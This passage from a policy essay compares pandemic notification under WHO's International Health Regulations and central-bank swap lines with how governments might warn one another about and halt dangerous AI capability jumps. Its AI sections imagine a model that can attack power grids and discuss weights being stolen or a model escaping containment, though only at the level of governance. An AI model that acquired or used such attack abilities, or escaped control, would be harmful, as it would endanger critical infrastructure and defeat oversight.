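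Monday's break-in would probably meet a similar test for AI, because nobody expected the ability and developers abroad might soon have it too. Under such a rule, officials who learned of it on Monday evening would have to warn other governments by Thursday evening, even though the model had hurt no one. Current AI laws would not require this warning.

One weakness of the deadlines is that the 24 hours begin only when officials finish their assessment. India, New Zealand and the United States proposed adding the 48-hour limit on assessment to the main article on notification (WHO, 2023), and Russia and Malaysia made a similar proposal. The article as the Council of the EU reproduces it still contains only the 24 hours, so the 48-hour limit remains in an annex about national capacities. Internal approval can also take time. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK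 National Focal Point communications protocol*, the focal point gets approval from the health ministry before it reports a confirmed case of a listed disease, though it may discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO sooner.

A government may also prefer to keep quiet, since news of an outbreak drives away tourists and trade. The Regulations therefore let WHO act on news reports and other unofficial sources. When WHO asks a government to verify a report, the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. But the Regulations set no penalty for a government that reports late, and governments are free to ignore WHO's recommendations.

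### SARS in 2003 and Ebola in 2014

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Guangdong, in southern China, on 16 November 2002. The international health rules then in force did not require China to report a new kind of pneumonia, and WHO received the first official account 87 days later, on 11 February 2003. That month, an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. In April, it advised people to postpone travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong, although no treaty gave it that role.

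Officials in Beijing concealed SARS cases until a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists about them. On 20 April 2003, the government dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor and raised its count for the capital from 37 cases to 339. WHO announced on 5 July that the known chains of transmission had ended. The epidemic had caused 8,096 cases and 774 deaths.

Independent governments contained SARS within four months of the global alert, but the way the virus spread made this easier. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) explains that people with SARS did not pass it on until several days after their symptoms began, so screening and isolation worked well. The same measures would have been much less effective against a virus that spread before people felt ill.

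The present rules performed badly in their first large Ebola epidemic. A child in a Guinean village fell ill in December 2013, but doctors did not recognize the disease as Ebola until March 2014. WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March. Within about a week, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called its geographic spread unprecedented, while WHO publicly played this down. WHO's director-general declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the announcement, when four countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths.

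WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June but worried that it could anger the affected countries and damage their economies, according to internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015. WHO was therefore slow for much the same reason a government might be, even though it had no economy of its own to protect. In September 2014, the UN Security Council called the epidemic a threat to international peace, and the United States, Britain and France sent personnel and built treatment centers. There had been more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths by the time the epidemic ended in 2016.

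### COVID-19 from December 2019 to March 2020

At its member states' request, WHO set up the Independent Panel, a group of former heads of government, health experts and others. The panel reconstructed the first weeks of COVID-19 from studies, interviews and internal WHO documents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices about an unknown pneumonia |
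| 31 December | WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 3 January 2020 | WHO formally asks China to verify the reports, and Chinese officials describe 44 cases |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | Scientists make the virus's genome public |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus passes between people |
| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee splits on whether to recommend a declaration |
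| 23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown, with 830 reported cases and 25 deaths |
| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

WHO learned of the outbreak in three ways on the same day. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask about media reports, a public website for disease alerts carried a translated article, and WHO's own office in China noticed a bulletin from Wuhan's health commission. None was a formal notification from the Chinese government. Several independent observers had been watching public sources, which is a strength of a decentralized system.

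At the emergency committee's first meeting, several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, and they disliked having to choose between a full emergency and nothing. The Panel concluded that the outbreak probably already met the criteria on 22 January, so the split delayed the declaration by eight days. Most governments then waited until March to take serious action.

The declaration was late, but governments lost far more time after it. Confirmed cases outside China rose from 98 on 30 January to about 37,000 on 11 March, doubling roughly every five days. At that rate, cases would have tripled in the eight days after the committee's first meeting. Confirmed cases rose nearly 400-fold in the 41 days between the declaration and 11 March. Wider testing explains part of the increase, so the true growth was slower.

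### What the inquiries found

The Panel blamed both the rules and the governments. It found the Regulations too cautious for a fast-moving respiratory virus, because officials have to verify information step by step before they can raise the alarm. It thought WHO should have told countries in early January to assume that the virus spread between people until evidence showed otherwise. It called February 2020 a "lost month". It thought many governments did not understand the threat or know how to respond, and that waiting seemed to have fewer downsides than acting on uncertain evidence.

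*The Lancet Commission on lessons for the future from the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sachs et al., 2022), a report by a group of experts under the economist Jeffrey Sachs, found that WHO had been too slow to warn about human-to-human transmission, declare an emergency, support the public use of masks and recognize that the virus spreads through the air. WHO replied that the Commission had misinterpreted the speed and scope of WHO's actions. The Commission also criticized most national governments. It put cumulative deaths at about 300 per million people in the Western Pacific, where many countries had experience of SARS, and about 4,000 per million in Europe and the Americas.

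If WHO had had the power to enforce all its advice in early 2020, it would have sped up slow governments but held back some of the fastest. It could have ordered governments to trace and isolate cases from 30 January, which would probably have saved many lives. A defender of the Leviathan argument could take this as proof that a warning is not enough. But WHO's committee also recommended no travel restrictions that day. New Zealand ignored this advice and closed its border to most foreign travelers from mainland China on 3 February, and it later had one of the lowest death rates in the world.

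### A faster alarm in 2026

The current Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how much a faster alarm helps on its own. A laboratory confirmed the rare Bundibugyo virus on 15 May 2026, and the World Health Organization's director-general declared a global health emergency two days later (Belge, 2026, *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DR Congo, Uganda a global health emergency*). He had received reports of 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri, and the capitals of Congo and Uganda had confirmed cases.

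| Outbreak | First known illness | WHO learns of the outbreak | Global alarm | Days from WHO's learning to the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 16 November 2002 | 11 February 2003 | 12 March 2003 | 29 |
| Ebola, West Africa | December 2013 | By 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | At least 138 |
| COVID-19 | December 2019 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Ebola, Congo | April 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 |

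(SARS preceded the present rules, so its alarm is WHO's global alert.)

This was much quicker than in 2014, but the virus had already been spreading for weeks or months. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* cites a Red Cross report that a series of deaths had frightened people in one mining area since 30 March. Kresge, Kinzelmann and Kew's *Ebola outbreak likely started months ago, spread undetected in Africa* explains that officials got false negatives because they had used tests for a different Ebola virus. WKYU's *This Ebola outbreak raises questions about when it all began* (2026) adds that staff had to send samples to specialized laboratories through a region with armed conflict and difficult roads. It also discusses whether American withdrawal from WHO and cuts to health agencies had weakened the response.

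By mid-August, DR Congo had more than 5,000 confirmed cases. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026) quotes the director-general as saying that the epidemic "had a big head start". WHO (2026) put the total at more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths on 17 November. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that when the committee met in August, Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July. Both governments received the same warning, but Uganda had far fewer cases to trace at the time.

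A laboratory could follow its procedure correctly and still wrongly report that a patient did not have Ebola, because its test could not detect the particular virus the patient had. Off-the-shelf tests of AI systems can likewise miss a new ability.

### Centralization within countries

China provides the best-known evidence for and against central control. Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, centralization gave the people closest to the evidence a reason to delay sharing it. On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates about patients with a SARS-like illness. Two days later, police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumors, and on 3 January they made Li sign a reprimand. The city reported no new cases for over a week that month, while local and provincial political meetings were under way. Wuhan's mayor later said on state television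 that, as a local official, he needed authorization to release information about the outbreak.

This delay may have led to many more infections. *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai et al., 2020) simulated the epidemic with travel data from mobile phones and estimated that China would have had 66 percent fewer cases by the end of February if it had acted one week earlier, and 95 percent fewer if three weeks earlier. Censorship caused only part of the delay, since doctors were also still uncertain how the virus spread, and nobody knows how many days censorship added.

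Once China's national leadership decided to act, it confined a city of 11 million people, and by mid-March 2020 the country was reporting almost no new local cases. The government kept its strict policy for nearly three years and then abandoned it within weeks in December 2022, when many old people still lacked booster shots. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao et al., 2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the next two months, with a range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. Central control made containment possible in 2020, but it also meant that one badly prepared exit affected the whole country.

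A democracy can suffer from centralization too. In early February 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent laboratories a COVID-19 test with a faulty component. Federal rules stopped most other laboratories from using their own tests until 29 February. South Korea had approved a private company's test on 4 February. The United States had other laboratories that could have done the work, but the government had made testing depend on one agency's test.

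The Panel reviewed 28 countries and found that most of those with aggressive containment had coordinated and centralized their national responses. This group included democracies such as New Zealand and South Korea as well as authoritarian states such as China and Vietnam. The Panel chose countries partly because they had the best, worst or median death rates, so its review is useful for finding possible explanations but poor for testing them.

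*Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences* (Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit, 2021) examined how soon European governments announced school closures, lockdowns and states of emergency. More centralized countries acted faster. So did countries with less effective governments and less social trust, perhaps because countries with more of both were too confident in their hospitals. The study measured the speed of announcements, and a faster announcement does not guarantee fewer deaths.

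Whether people obey the rules may also matter. In *Democracy, Culture, and Contagion*, Frey, Chen and Presidente (2020) compared data on people's movements in 111 countries. Autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns, but at a given level of strictness, democracies reduced travel by about 20 percent more. In *Political regime and COVID 19 death rate*, Cassan and Van Steenvoort (2021) found that autocracies reported lower death rates, but the difference disappeared after accounting for characteristics that countries had before the pandemic.

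The broadest of these studies, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), covered 177 countries and territories and adjusted infection and death rates for factors such as age and climate. Trust in government and in other people predicted which countries did well, while official preparedness scores did not. If the association is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13 percent of infections, and raising people's trust in one another to Denmark's level would have prevented 40 percent.

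All these comparisons depend on poor data. WHO later estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, while governments had reported 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19. Autocracies could have hidden deaths to look more successful than they were, but undercounting was not limited to them. WHO's estimate for India, a democracy, was about ten times the official toll, and the Indian government rejected it. The evidence suggests that central governments can give orders sooner, but it does not show that they save more lives overall.

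### What decentralized science did well

During the SARS epidemic, the WHO connected 11 laboratories in several countries, and within a month they had identified a new coronavirus as the cause. Scientists at a military institute in Beijing had probably found it earlier, but they did not publicly challenge a senior expert who had told state media that the disease came from a bacterium. Scientists abroad did not answer to him, so his mistake did not delay their work.

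Sharing was faster in 2020. A team in Shanghai and a colleague in Australia published the virus's genome on 11 January, apparently without official permission, and the authorities closed the Shanghai laboratory the next day for "rectification". By 20 January, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases, an international fund called the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations was supporting vaccine work at Moderna and Oxford University. Moderna gave its first trial dose 65 days after the genome appeared, and Britain authorized a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December.

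Nobody had to choose the winning design in advance. The University of Queensland gave up its candidate in December 2020 and Merck gave up two the following month, but other vaccines were already in use. This is what one would expect of a best-effort task. Central money still helped a great deal. By November 2020, a single US agency had committed $14 billion to vaccines, treatments and tests.

Independent governments did much worse at distributing the vaccines. By spring 2021, several rich countries had secured enough doses for twice their populations, while fewer than 1 percent of people in the poorest countries had received one. COVAX, the international purchasing scheme, aimed to buy two billion doses by the end of that year and had shipped about 30 million by mid-March. A world authority could have allocated doses differently, but only if the countries making them had allowed it.

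### The new rules and the unfinished treaty

Governments amended the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024. WHO (2024) notified them of the changes that September, and the amendments took effect for most countries a year later. They create a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency", which the director-general did not use for Ebola this May. They also require each country to name an authority to carry out the Regulations, and set up a committee that can encourage compliance but not punish anyone. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026.

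A separate treaty has taken longer. In May 2021, the Independent Panel asked governments to adopt a pandemic convention within six months. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement four years later, on 20 May 2025. The Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026) reports that countries cannot consider ratifying it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that come from them. They missed their first deadline, May 2026, and now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

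KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes a dispute over sharing pathogen data in which both sides have understandable reasons. Richer countries want scientists everywhere to get data on new pathogens quickly, as they did in January 2020. Poorer countries have shared data before and then waited for vaccines, so they want guarantees of drugs and vaccines in return. Some would restrict the data to users who sign a contract with WHO.

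Governments could have a similar argument about AI. Foreign banks heard about the danger of Claude Mythos Preview before they could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. A country that has to report AI incidents to Washington might reasonably ask for access to defensive tools in return. Negotiators could avoid some delay by agreeing on warnings first and leaving access for a second treaty, but poorer countries would then lose their leverage.

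### Which lessons apply to AI

An AI agreement could copy the Regulations' permanent contacts, short deadlines, and questions that oblige officials to report an unusual event before they are certain what it is. It should also let the receiving body act on unofficial reports, because the affected government may not want to report. The experience of COVID-19 suggests that a warning should also trigger measures agreed in advance. For example, a warning could oblige every major developer to run the same test within two days, which would avoid a debate about whether to wait.

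An AI model is easier to contain than a virus before its weights leave the developer, and much harder afterwards. A virus spreads without anyone's decision, but Monday's model stays on the developer's machines unless someone steals it, publishes it or lets it escape. People infected with Ebola take 2 to 21 days to fall ill and usually cannot infect others before then, so health workers have a chance to find and isolate them. A stolen model allows no such delay, because the thief can use it at once.

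Another difference is that no single organization controls the evidence of an outbreak. Doctors in Wuhan could send a patient's sample to a private laboratory, and foreign observers could read local news. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that private companies hold most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. Independent evaluators inside the companies and protected channels for their employees would have to provide the kind of information that hospitals and journalists provided in Wuhan.

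Finally, almost nobody wants a dangerous virus to keep spreading. Governments resist health measures because of their cost, but they lose nothing useful when the disease disappears. They are more possessive of virus samples that have a use. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with WHO around the start of 2007 because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. A powerful AI model is far more valuable to its owner than any virus sample. A developer that halts internal use of Monday's model loses its help in writing code, and a government that learns the model can attack power grids may want to keep that ability for its own military.

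## What financial crises show about coordination among central banks

In a financial crisis, as in an AI emergency but not an epidemic, the danger comes from profitable companies that their governments want to keep. Finance also offers the best-known case of independent national bodies acting together within days. Central banks issue their countries' currencies and answer to no world authority, yet in the autumn of 2008 and again in March 2020, they sent hundreds of billions of dollars across borders to calm a panic. Supporters of decentralized governance can reasonably cite this, but one central bank supplied nearly all the money, so it is debatable how decentralized the response was.

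### Why foreign banks ran out of dollars

Before 2007, many European banks bought American mortgage securities, which paid out in dollars over many years. They financed these purchases with dollars borrowed for days or weeks at a time, so they had to keep finding lenders. On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds invested in such securities. Lenders could no longer tell which banks were sound, and many held on to their dollars.

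A sound bank that runs short of money can normally borrow from its central bank. But the European Central Bank (ECB) creates euros, and European banks owed dollars, which only the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) can create. The euro area's central banks held about $200 billion in foreign currency, according to *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (Sheets, Truman and Lowery, 2018), but the ECB eventually needed more than $310 billion. Central banks with larger reserves could have sold them, but selling large amounts of US government bonds during a panic might have destabilized that market too, and it would have moved existing dollars around without adding any.

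The dollar shortage also disrupted the overnight lending market in New York. European banks needed dollars early in their working day, so they rushed to borrow when the market opened and drove up the interest rate the Fed was trying to control. The rate fell sharply after Europe closed. The Fed therefore had a domestic reason to help foreign banks well before the worst of the crisis.

### How a swap line works

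A swap line lets one central bank borrow another's currency against its own, as the Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines* describes. For example, if one euro is worth $1.25, the ECB can borrow $10 billion from the Federal Reserve for a week by providing €8 billion in exchange.

1. The ECB gives the Fed €8 billion and receives $10 billion.
2. The ECB lends the dollars to banks in the euro area. It decides which banks get them and what security they must provide.
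3. A week later, the banks repay the ECB.
4. The ECB returns the $10 billion and gets back its €8 billion, at the original exchange rate.
5. The ECB pays the Fed interest. At an annual rate of 3 percent, the week costs about $5.8 million.

If the euro falls to $1.20 during the week, the €8 billion is worth only $9.6 billion, but the Fed still gets $10 billion back. If a German bank fails while owing $1 billion of the money, the ECB bears the loss. The Fed would lose money only if the ECB itself failed to pay, and even then the Fed would still have the euros.

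Fed officials also considered lending directly to foreign banks, which would have meant judging many institutions they barely knew. They wanted to avoid a loss, and the Fed's chair, Ben Bernanke, argued that each country's central bank was best placed to assess its own banks. His argument reflects Elinor Ostrom's point about local knowledge.

The Fed approved the first swap line, for the ECB, on 6 December 2007, 119 days after BNP Paribas froze its funds. Officials on both sides had been reluctant. Some at the Fed thought foreign central banks should use their own reserves, or feared that a dramatic measure would frighten markets. The ECB preferred to treat the dollar shortage as an American problem and to present itself as merely passing the dollars on. Inventing the arrangement took this long even though the central bankers already knew one another and the Fed had used swap lines for other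 purposes for decades.

### Lehman Brothers and the following weeks

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank with $639 billion in assets, was close to collapse by Friday, 12 September 2008. US officials spent the weekend trying to sell it to the British bank Barclays, and other Wall Street firms were willing to help finance the bad assets that Barclays did not want. But someone had to guarantee Lehman's trades until the sale closed. For Barclays to do so, British rules required a shareholder vote, which could have taken a month or more. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's regulator, would not waive the vote. The Fed would not provide the guarantee either, and later said it had no legal power to lend without adequate security. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

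American officials complained that Britain had blocked a nearly finished deal. British officials replied that they had never received a complete proposal, and they did not want British taxpayers to back a bank that the US government would not support. The deal failed even though the two sides had talked throughout the weekend, because neither government would accept a potentially enormous loss on the other's behalf and nobody could order it to. This is one of the best examples in finance for the Leviathan argument, although a single authority that read the law as the Fed did would also have been stuck.

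After Lehman's failure, central banks acted much faster than they had in 2007.

| Date | Event | Days after Lehman's bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2008 | The Fed adds swap lines for Japan, Britain and Canada | 3 |
| 29 September | The Fed raises the limits on all lines to a total of $620 billion | 14 |
| 8 October | Six central banks cut interest rates together | 23 |
| 13–14 October | The Fed removes the limits for the ECB, Britain, Switzerland and Japan | 28–29 |
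| 29 October | The Fed approves lines for Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea | 44 |
| 14–15 November | The G20's leaders meet in Washington | 60 |
| Mid-December | Swap loans peak at more than $580 billion | About 90 |
| 2 April 2009 | The G20's leaders meet in London and create the Financial Stability Board | 199 |

In *Bankers' Trust*, Sahasrabuddhe (2025) judges that the joint rate cut, which made front pages as a display of unity, had at best a modest effect on the markets. The swap lines probably did more. Before Lehman failed, the Fed's partners could borrow at most $67 billion, and by mid-September they had drawn $62 billion. By the end of October they had drawn $500 billion.

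Research cited by Sheets and colleagues found that the extra cost of borrowing dollars fell substantially only after the Fed removed the limits. This makes sense, because a limited line gives each bank a reason to borrow early in case the others exhaust it. But the British and American governments also announced in those two days that they would put public money into their largest banks, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the swaps. Sheets and his colleagues held senior posts at the Fed and the Treasury during the crisis, so they know the program in detail and have an interest in its reputation.

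In Washington in 2008, the G20 leaders promised not to raise new barriers to trade. Within about six months, 17 of the 20 members had broken the promise, according to Drezner's *The Irony of Global Economic Governance* (2012). The damage was small, since the new barriers affected less than 0.8 percent of world trade in the first year. Still, the pledge was that year's nearest equivalent to a mutual halt, because every government had to refrain from something it found useful.

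In London the leaders agreed to triple the resources of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to $750 billion. They also turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board and gave it more members and wider responsibilities. The Board proposes standards and reviews whether countries follow them, but cannot force countries to adopt them. In 2010 the G20 approved new rules on how much capital banks must hold. These took two years to negotiate, compared with more than six for the previous version.

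### The countries left out

The Fed opened swap lines with 14 central banks and refused at least seven others. After Lehman's failure, its policy committee hardly debated the lines for rich countries but argued much more about those for Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea. Each of these four received a $30 billion line and needed approval for every drawing. Bernanke consulted the Treasury secretary and the secretary of state, who both thought these were the right four countries. Donald Kohn, then the Fed's vice chairman, later recalled that it was "uncomfortable" to judge other countries' economic policies.

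A swap line from the Fed helped a country by more than the dollars it supplied. South Korea had ample reserves and spent heavily from them, but its markets did not calm. Tensions eased when its central bank lent out dollars borrowed from the Fed, perhaps because the country was no longer using up its own reserves.

India's economy was also worth over $1 trillion, and US banks had lent more there than in several countries that received lines. The Fed still refused India a line, and India got dollars from Japan instead. Sahasrabuddhe attributes such differences partly to personal trust. Mexico's central bank governor, Guillermo Ortiz, had friends at the Fed, while India's governor, Duvvuri Subbarao, was a former finance official outside that circle. Her evidence includes interviews with many of the people involved, but officials may overrate their friendships in hindsight. About twenty requests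 are also too few to separate the effect of trust from that of a country's size or diplomatic importance.

Iceland fared worst. Its banks had grown to roughly ten times the country's annual output, far too large for its central bank to rescue. The governor, Davíð Oddsson, repeatedly asked the Fed for a swap line and sought help from Britain. The Fed judged Iceland too small to matter. Several European central bankers had stopped trusting Oddsson, partly because Iceland had signed an agreement with its Nordic neighbors promising reforms and, in the Swedish governor's view, delivered none.

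Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in early October. The government protected deposits at home but left foreign savers unsure whether they would get their money back. On 8 October, the day of the joint rate cut, Britain used an antiterrorism law to freeze the British assets of Landsbanki, one of the three.

Britain's action was an extreme form of ring-fencing, in which a national regulator stops a bank's local money from leaving to pay its debts elsewhere. German regulators had frozen Lehman's German bank on the day of the bankruptcy. Each regulator had good reason to act, because a regulator that waited might lose the money. But regulators who expect this of one another will freeze assets sooner, which makes an orderly rescue harder. The US order of June 2026 against Claude Mythos 5 had a similar effect on any allied companies that were using the model for defense.

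### The euro area's delay

In October 2009, a new Greek government revealed that the country's deficit was far larger than its predecessor had reported. Lenders lost confidence in Greece and then in other euro-area countries, and dollars became scarce again. On 8 May 2010, the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, called Bernanke to ask for new swap lines to replace those that had expired in February. The Fed's policy committee met by phone the next day, a Sunday, and agreed.

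Europe's governments took much longer to deal with the debts themselves. They arranged a first loan to Greece in May 2010, but every large step needed the consent of all the euro countries. In October 2011, Slovakia's parliament rejected an expansion of the common rescue fund, and the other 16 had to wait. The parliament approved it two days later, after the Slovak government agreed to early elections.

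The panic eased after 26 July 2012, when Trichet's successor, Mario Draghi, said the ECB would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The ECB then announced a program to buy the bonds of troubled governments. Spain's and Italy's borrowing costs fell, although the ECB never bought any bonds under it.

The ECB's announcement achieved what 17 governments had failed to achieve in more than two years, which defenders of central authority can cite as evidence. But the ECB had existed throughout the crisis, and it was slow to respond while its own officials doubted their mandate. It raised interest rates twice in 2011 while the panic was spreading. Its leaders disagreed about whether European treaties let it support governments in this way, and the European Court of Justice settled the question in its favor only in 2015.

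### March 2020 and Credit Suisse

In 2013, the Fed and five other central banks made their swap lines permanent. Nathan Sheets, who helped design the program, had warned colleagues in 2009 that the people who ran it would have moved on within ten years, leaving their successors to work everything out again.

The permanent lines saved a lot of time when Covid-19 reached the markets. On 15 March 2020, four days after WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, the Fed and its five partners announced cheaper dollar loans. This was the first of several joint announcements that Notes on the Crises (2020) dates to 15–20 March. On 19 March the Fed reopened temporary lines with the nine other central banks that had received them in 2008. Exante Data's *Fed swap lines during the 2020 global pandemic* reports that loans rose from almost nothing on 18 March to $449 billion on 27 May. Brookings' *What are Federal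 Reserve swap lines?* puts the peak at $470 billion.

The Swiss government dealt with a failing bank almost as quickly in March 2023. Credit Suisse had been losing customers for months after a series of scandals. On 15 March, its largest shareholder ruled out investing more, and the share price fell by as much as 30 percent. Switzerland's central bank offered emergency loans that night. By Sunday, 19 March, the government had arranged for UBS, the country's other large bank, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion Swiss francs. The Fed and its five partners announced the same day that they would offer dollars daily instead of weekly.

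UBS and Credit Suisse would normally have needed their shareholders' approval, as Barclays would have in 2008. The Swiss government removed this requirement by emergency decree. Officials also wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds. A Swiss court ruled this unlawful in October 2025, and the regulator appealed.

Switzerland rescued Credit Suisse quickly, but it did not use the plan prepared for the bank's failure. After 2008, the Financial Stability Board had asked countries to plan jointly for the failure of each large international bank. Swiss, American and British officials had done so for Credit Suisse, and their plan would have kept the bank open by converting some of its debt into shares. The Swiss chose a sale instead because they judged it less likely to spread panic. The years of planning may still have helped, because the officials knew one another and the bank's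 structure.

### Institutions or American power

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, summed up the response to the 2008 financial crisis with the slogan "the system worked." Four years after the crisis began, world industrial output was 10 percent higher than at the start, whereas at the same point in the Great Depression it had been a third lower. Drezner credits international institutions such as the G20 and the World Trade Organization (WTO), but also American power and broad agreement among economists that governments should keep trade open.

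Drezner's best evidence for institutions comes from trade. The US share of world imports had fallen from 18.1 percent to 12.3 percent in a decade, and Washington showed little leadership on trade. World trade recovered anyway, which he attributes partly to the WTO's procedure for settling disputes.

The historian Adam Tooze emphasizes the Fed's role much more. *Back from the Brink?*, a strategy+business review of his book *Crashed*, reports his view that the swap lines made the Fed a lender of last resort to the world's banks. He thinks it is misleading to see 2008 as a decline in American power. Another review, GlobalCapital's *Clearing up the crash*, notes that European politicians blamed the crisis on American and British finance at the time, though no central bank benefited more from the swap lines than the ECB.

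Another political scientist, Daniel McDowell, argues that the Fed lent abroad to defend the US economy. American lenders could lose money if foreign banks failed, the scramble for dollars was raising American interest rates, and the dollar was rising sharply. Sheets and colleagues largely agree, describing the Fed's motive as enlightened self-interest.

The evidence from the emergency favors Tooze and McDowell. The IMF, the international institution responsible for lending to countries in a crisis, had only about $250 billion available, less than half of what the Fed's partners had borrowed by December. In October it hurriedly created a new type of loan for well-run economies, but no country took one. Drezner's account better fits the following years, when governments had to keep trade open and rewrite banking rules.

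Institutions also helped central bankers get to know one another. Several told Sahasrabuddhe that they had built trust over private dinners at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, an organization owned by central banks. That trust probably made the telephone calls easier, although it could not supply dollars.

Mehrling (2021), in *Where's My Swap Line?*, describes a three-tier system. The countries with the best credit get a swap line, others can borrow against good collateral, and the rest get neither. In his view, the Fed has in practice become the world's central bank. But its legal mandate is domestic, so a government that relies on the Fed has to hope that its own crisis will also threaten the United States. Brookings reports that some foreign officials have begun to doubt whether the Fed will be as willing to lend in future. Under one proposal, 14 central banks would lend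 one another their dollar reserves. In a crisis, however, they might have to sell US government bonds to raise the cash, which the swap lines were meant to prevent.

The Fed's power was also hard for the public to supervise. Top officials sometimes met in groups too small for the open-meetings law to apply. When a congressman asked Bernanke in 2009 which foreign banks had received the half a trillion dollars, he said he didn't know. This was true, because the other central banks had chosen the borrowers.

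The Fed offered foreign central banks dollar swap lines that they wanted, and it did not compel them to do anything. Brazil and Singapore never used theirs. Defenders of central authority might cite the Fed as an example because it acted alone and the rest of the world benefited, but an authority that halts AI training has to make developers give up work they want to continue.

### Whether the conditions hold for AI

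Central bankers succeeded under unusually favorable conditions, several of which also appear in an analysis by Chatham House, a British think tank.

Few people had to agree during the 2008 financial crisis because the leaders of four or five central banks made the most important decisions. AI governance has a similar advantage for now, since few companies can train a leading model. But AI developers compete for customers and investors, so they can gain from each other's mistakes in a way that the Fed and the Bank of England do not.

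Central bankers were also in regular contact, and they could leave out anyone they distrusted. The safety institutes in the Network have regular contact too, but their governments could not leave China out of a halt to training, because a halt fails if any country able to do the training continues.

Shared expertise mattered less than one might expect. Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England, initially saw the crisis as a healthy correction after years of excessive risk-taking, while Bernanke feared the whole economy would collapse. They could still cooperate because both could see how expensive it had become to borrow dollars. That price was public and changed daily. No AI test provides such a measure, as Anthropic and the Commerce Department found in June when they disagreed about how serious the weakness in Claude Fable 5 was.

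The Fed also relied on existing legal authority at home, Section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act, which covers its ordinary market operations, so it did not have to ask Congress for a new law. *The Federal Reserve's Questionable Legal Basis for Foreign Central Bank Liquidity Swaps* (Perry, 2020) disputes that this authority was sufficient, but the Fed was confident enough to act within days. Federal officials have no comparable power to halt the training or internal use of an AI model.

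Central bankers also had the advantage that stock markets close at weekends. Officials tried to save Lehman over a weekend and failed. They reopened the swap lines in 2010, made them cheaper in 2020 and arranged the sale of Credit Suisse in 2023, all on Sundays. An AI model runs all week, so officials would get a similar break only if the developer halted internal use while they talked.

The incentives differ even more. The collapse of foreign banks would have hurt the United States, and the Fed earned interest by preventing it. It typically charged one percentage point above a market rate, and that extra point was worth about $16 million a day at the peak. A halt to training hurts the leading developer most, because it has the largest lead to lose, and much of the harm from continuing may fall on other countries.

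Finally, the Fed could offer swap lines without every country's agreement. If Sweden had refused one, Japan could still have used one. No government or company has a comparable tool for imposing a halt. The closest equivalent may be US export controls on advanced chips, which Washington can tighten on its own. Tighter controls could slow a foreign developer's next model, but they would not stop the developer from using the chips it already has.

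A swap line is a better precedent for sharing defenses. On Wednesday of the imagined week, the US government and the developer could let Britain's AI Security Institute use Monday's dangerous model to look for flaws in British power grids. The institute would choose which operators to help and be responsible for any misuse, much as the ECB chose its borrowers and bore the losses. But unlike the ECB, which could return its dollars after a week, the institute could not give back what it had learned about attacking a grid. Each additional institute with access would also give thieves another way to reach the model, whereas the Fed could lend to 14 central banks without making its own dollars less safe.

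## Advance agreements compared with a standing central authority

The Federal Reserve could extend its swap lines within three days of Lehman's failure because it had worked out the arrangement nine months earlier. Supporters of decentralized governance will conclude that independent bodies can act quickly if they settle the terms beforehand, while supporters of the Leviathan argument will answer that only one institution could create the dollars. For AI, the first reading favors an advance agreement, in which governments and developers decide now who will warn, test and stop, and each carries out its own part when a capability jump occurs. The second favors a standing central authority that decides what to do and orders the others to comply.

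### WannaCry and two other crises

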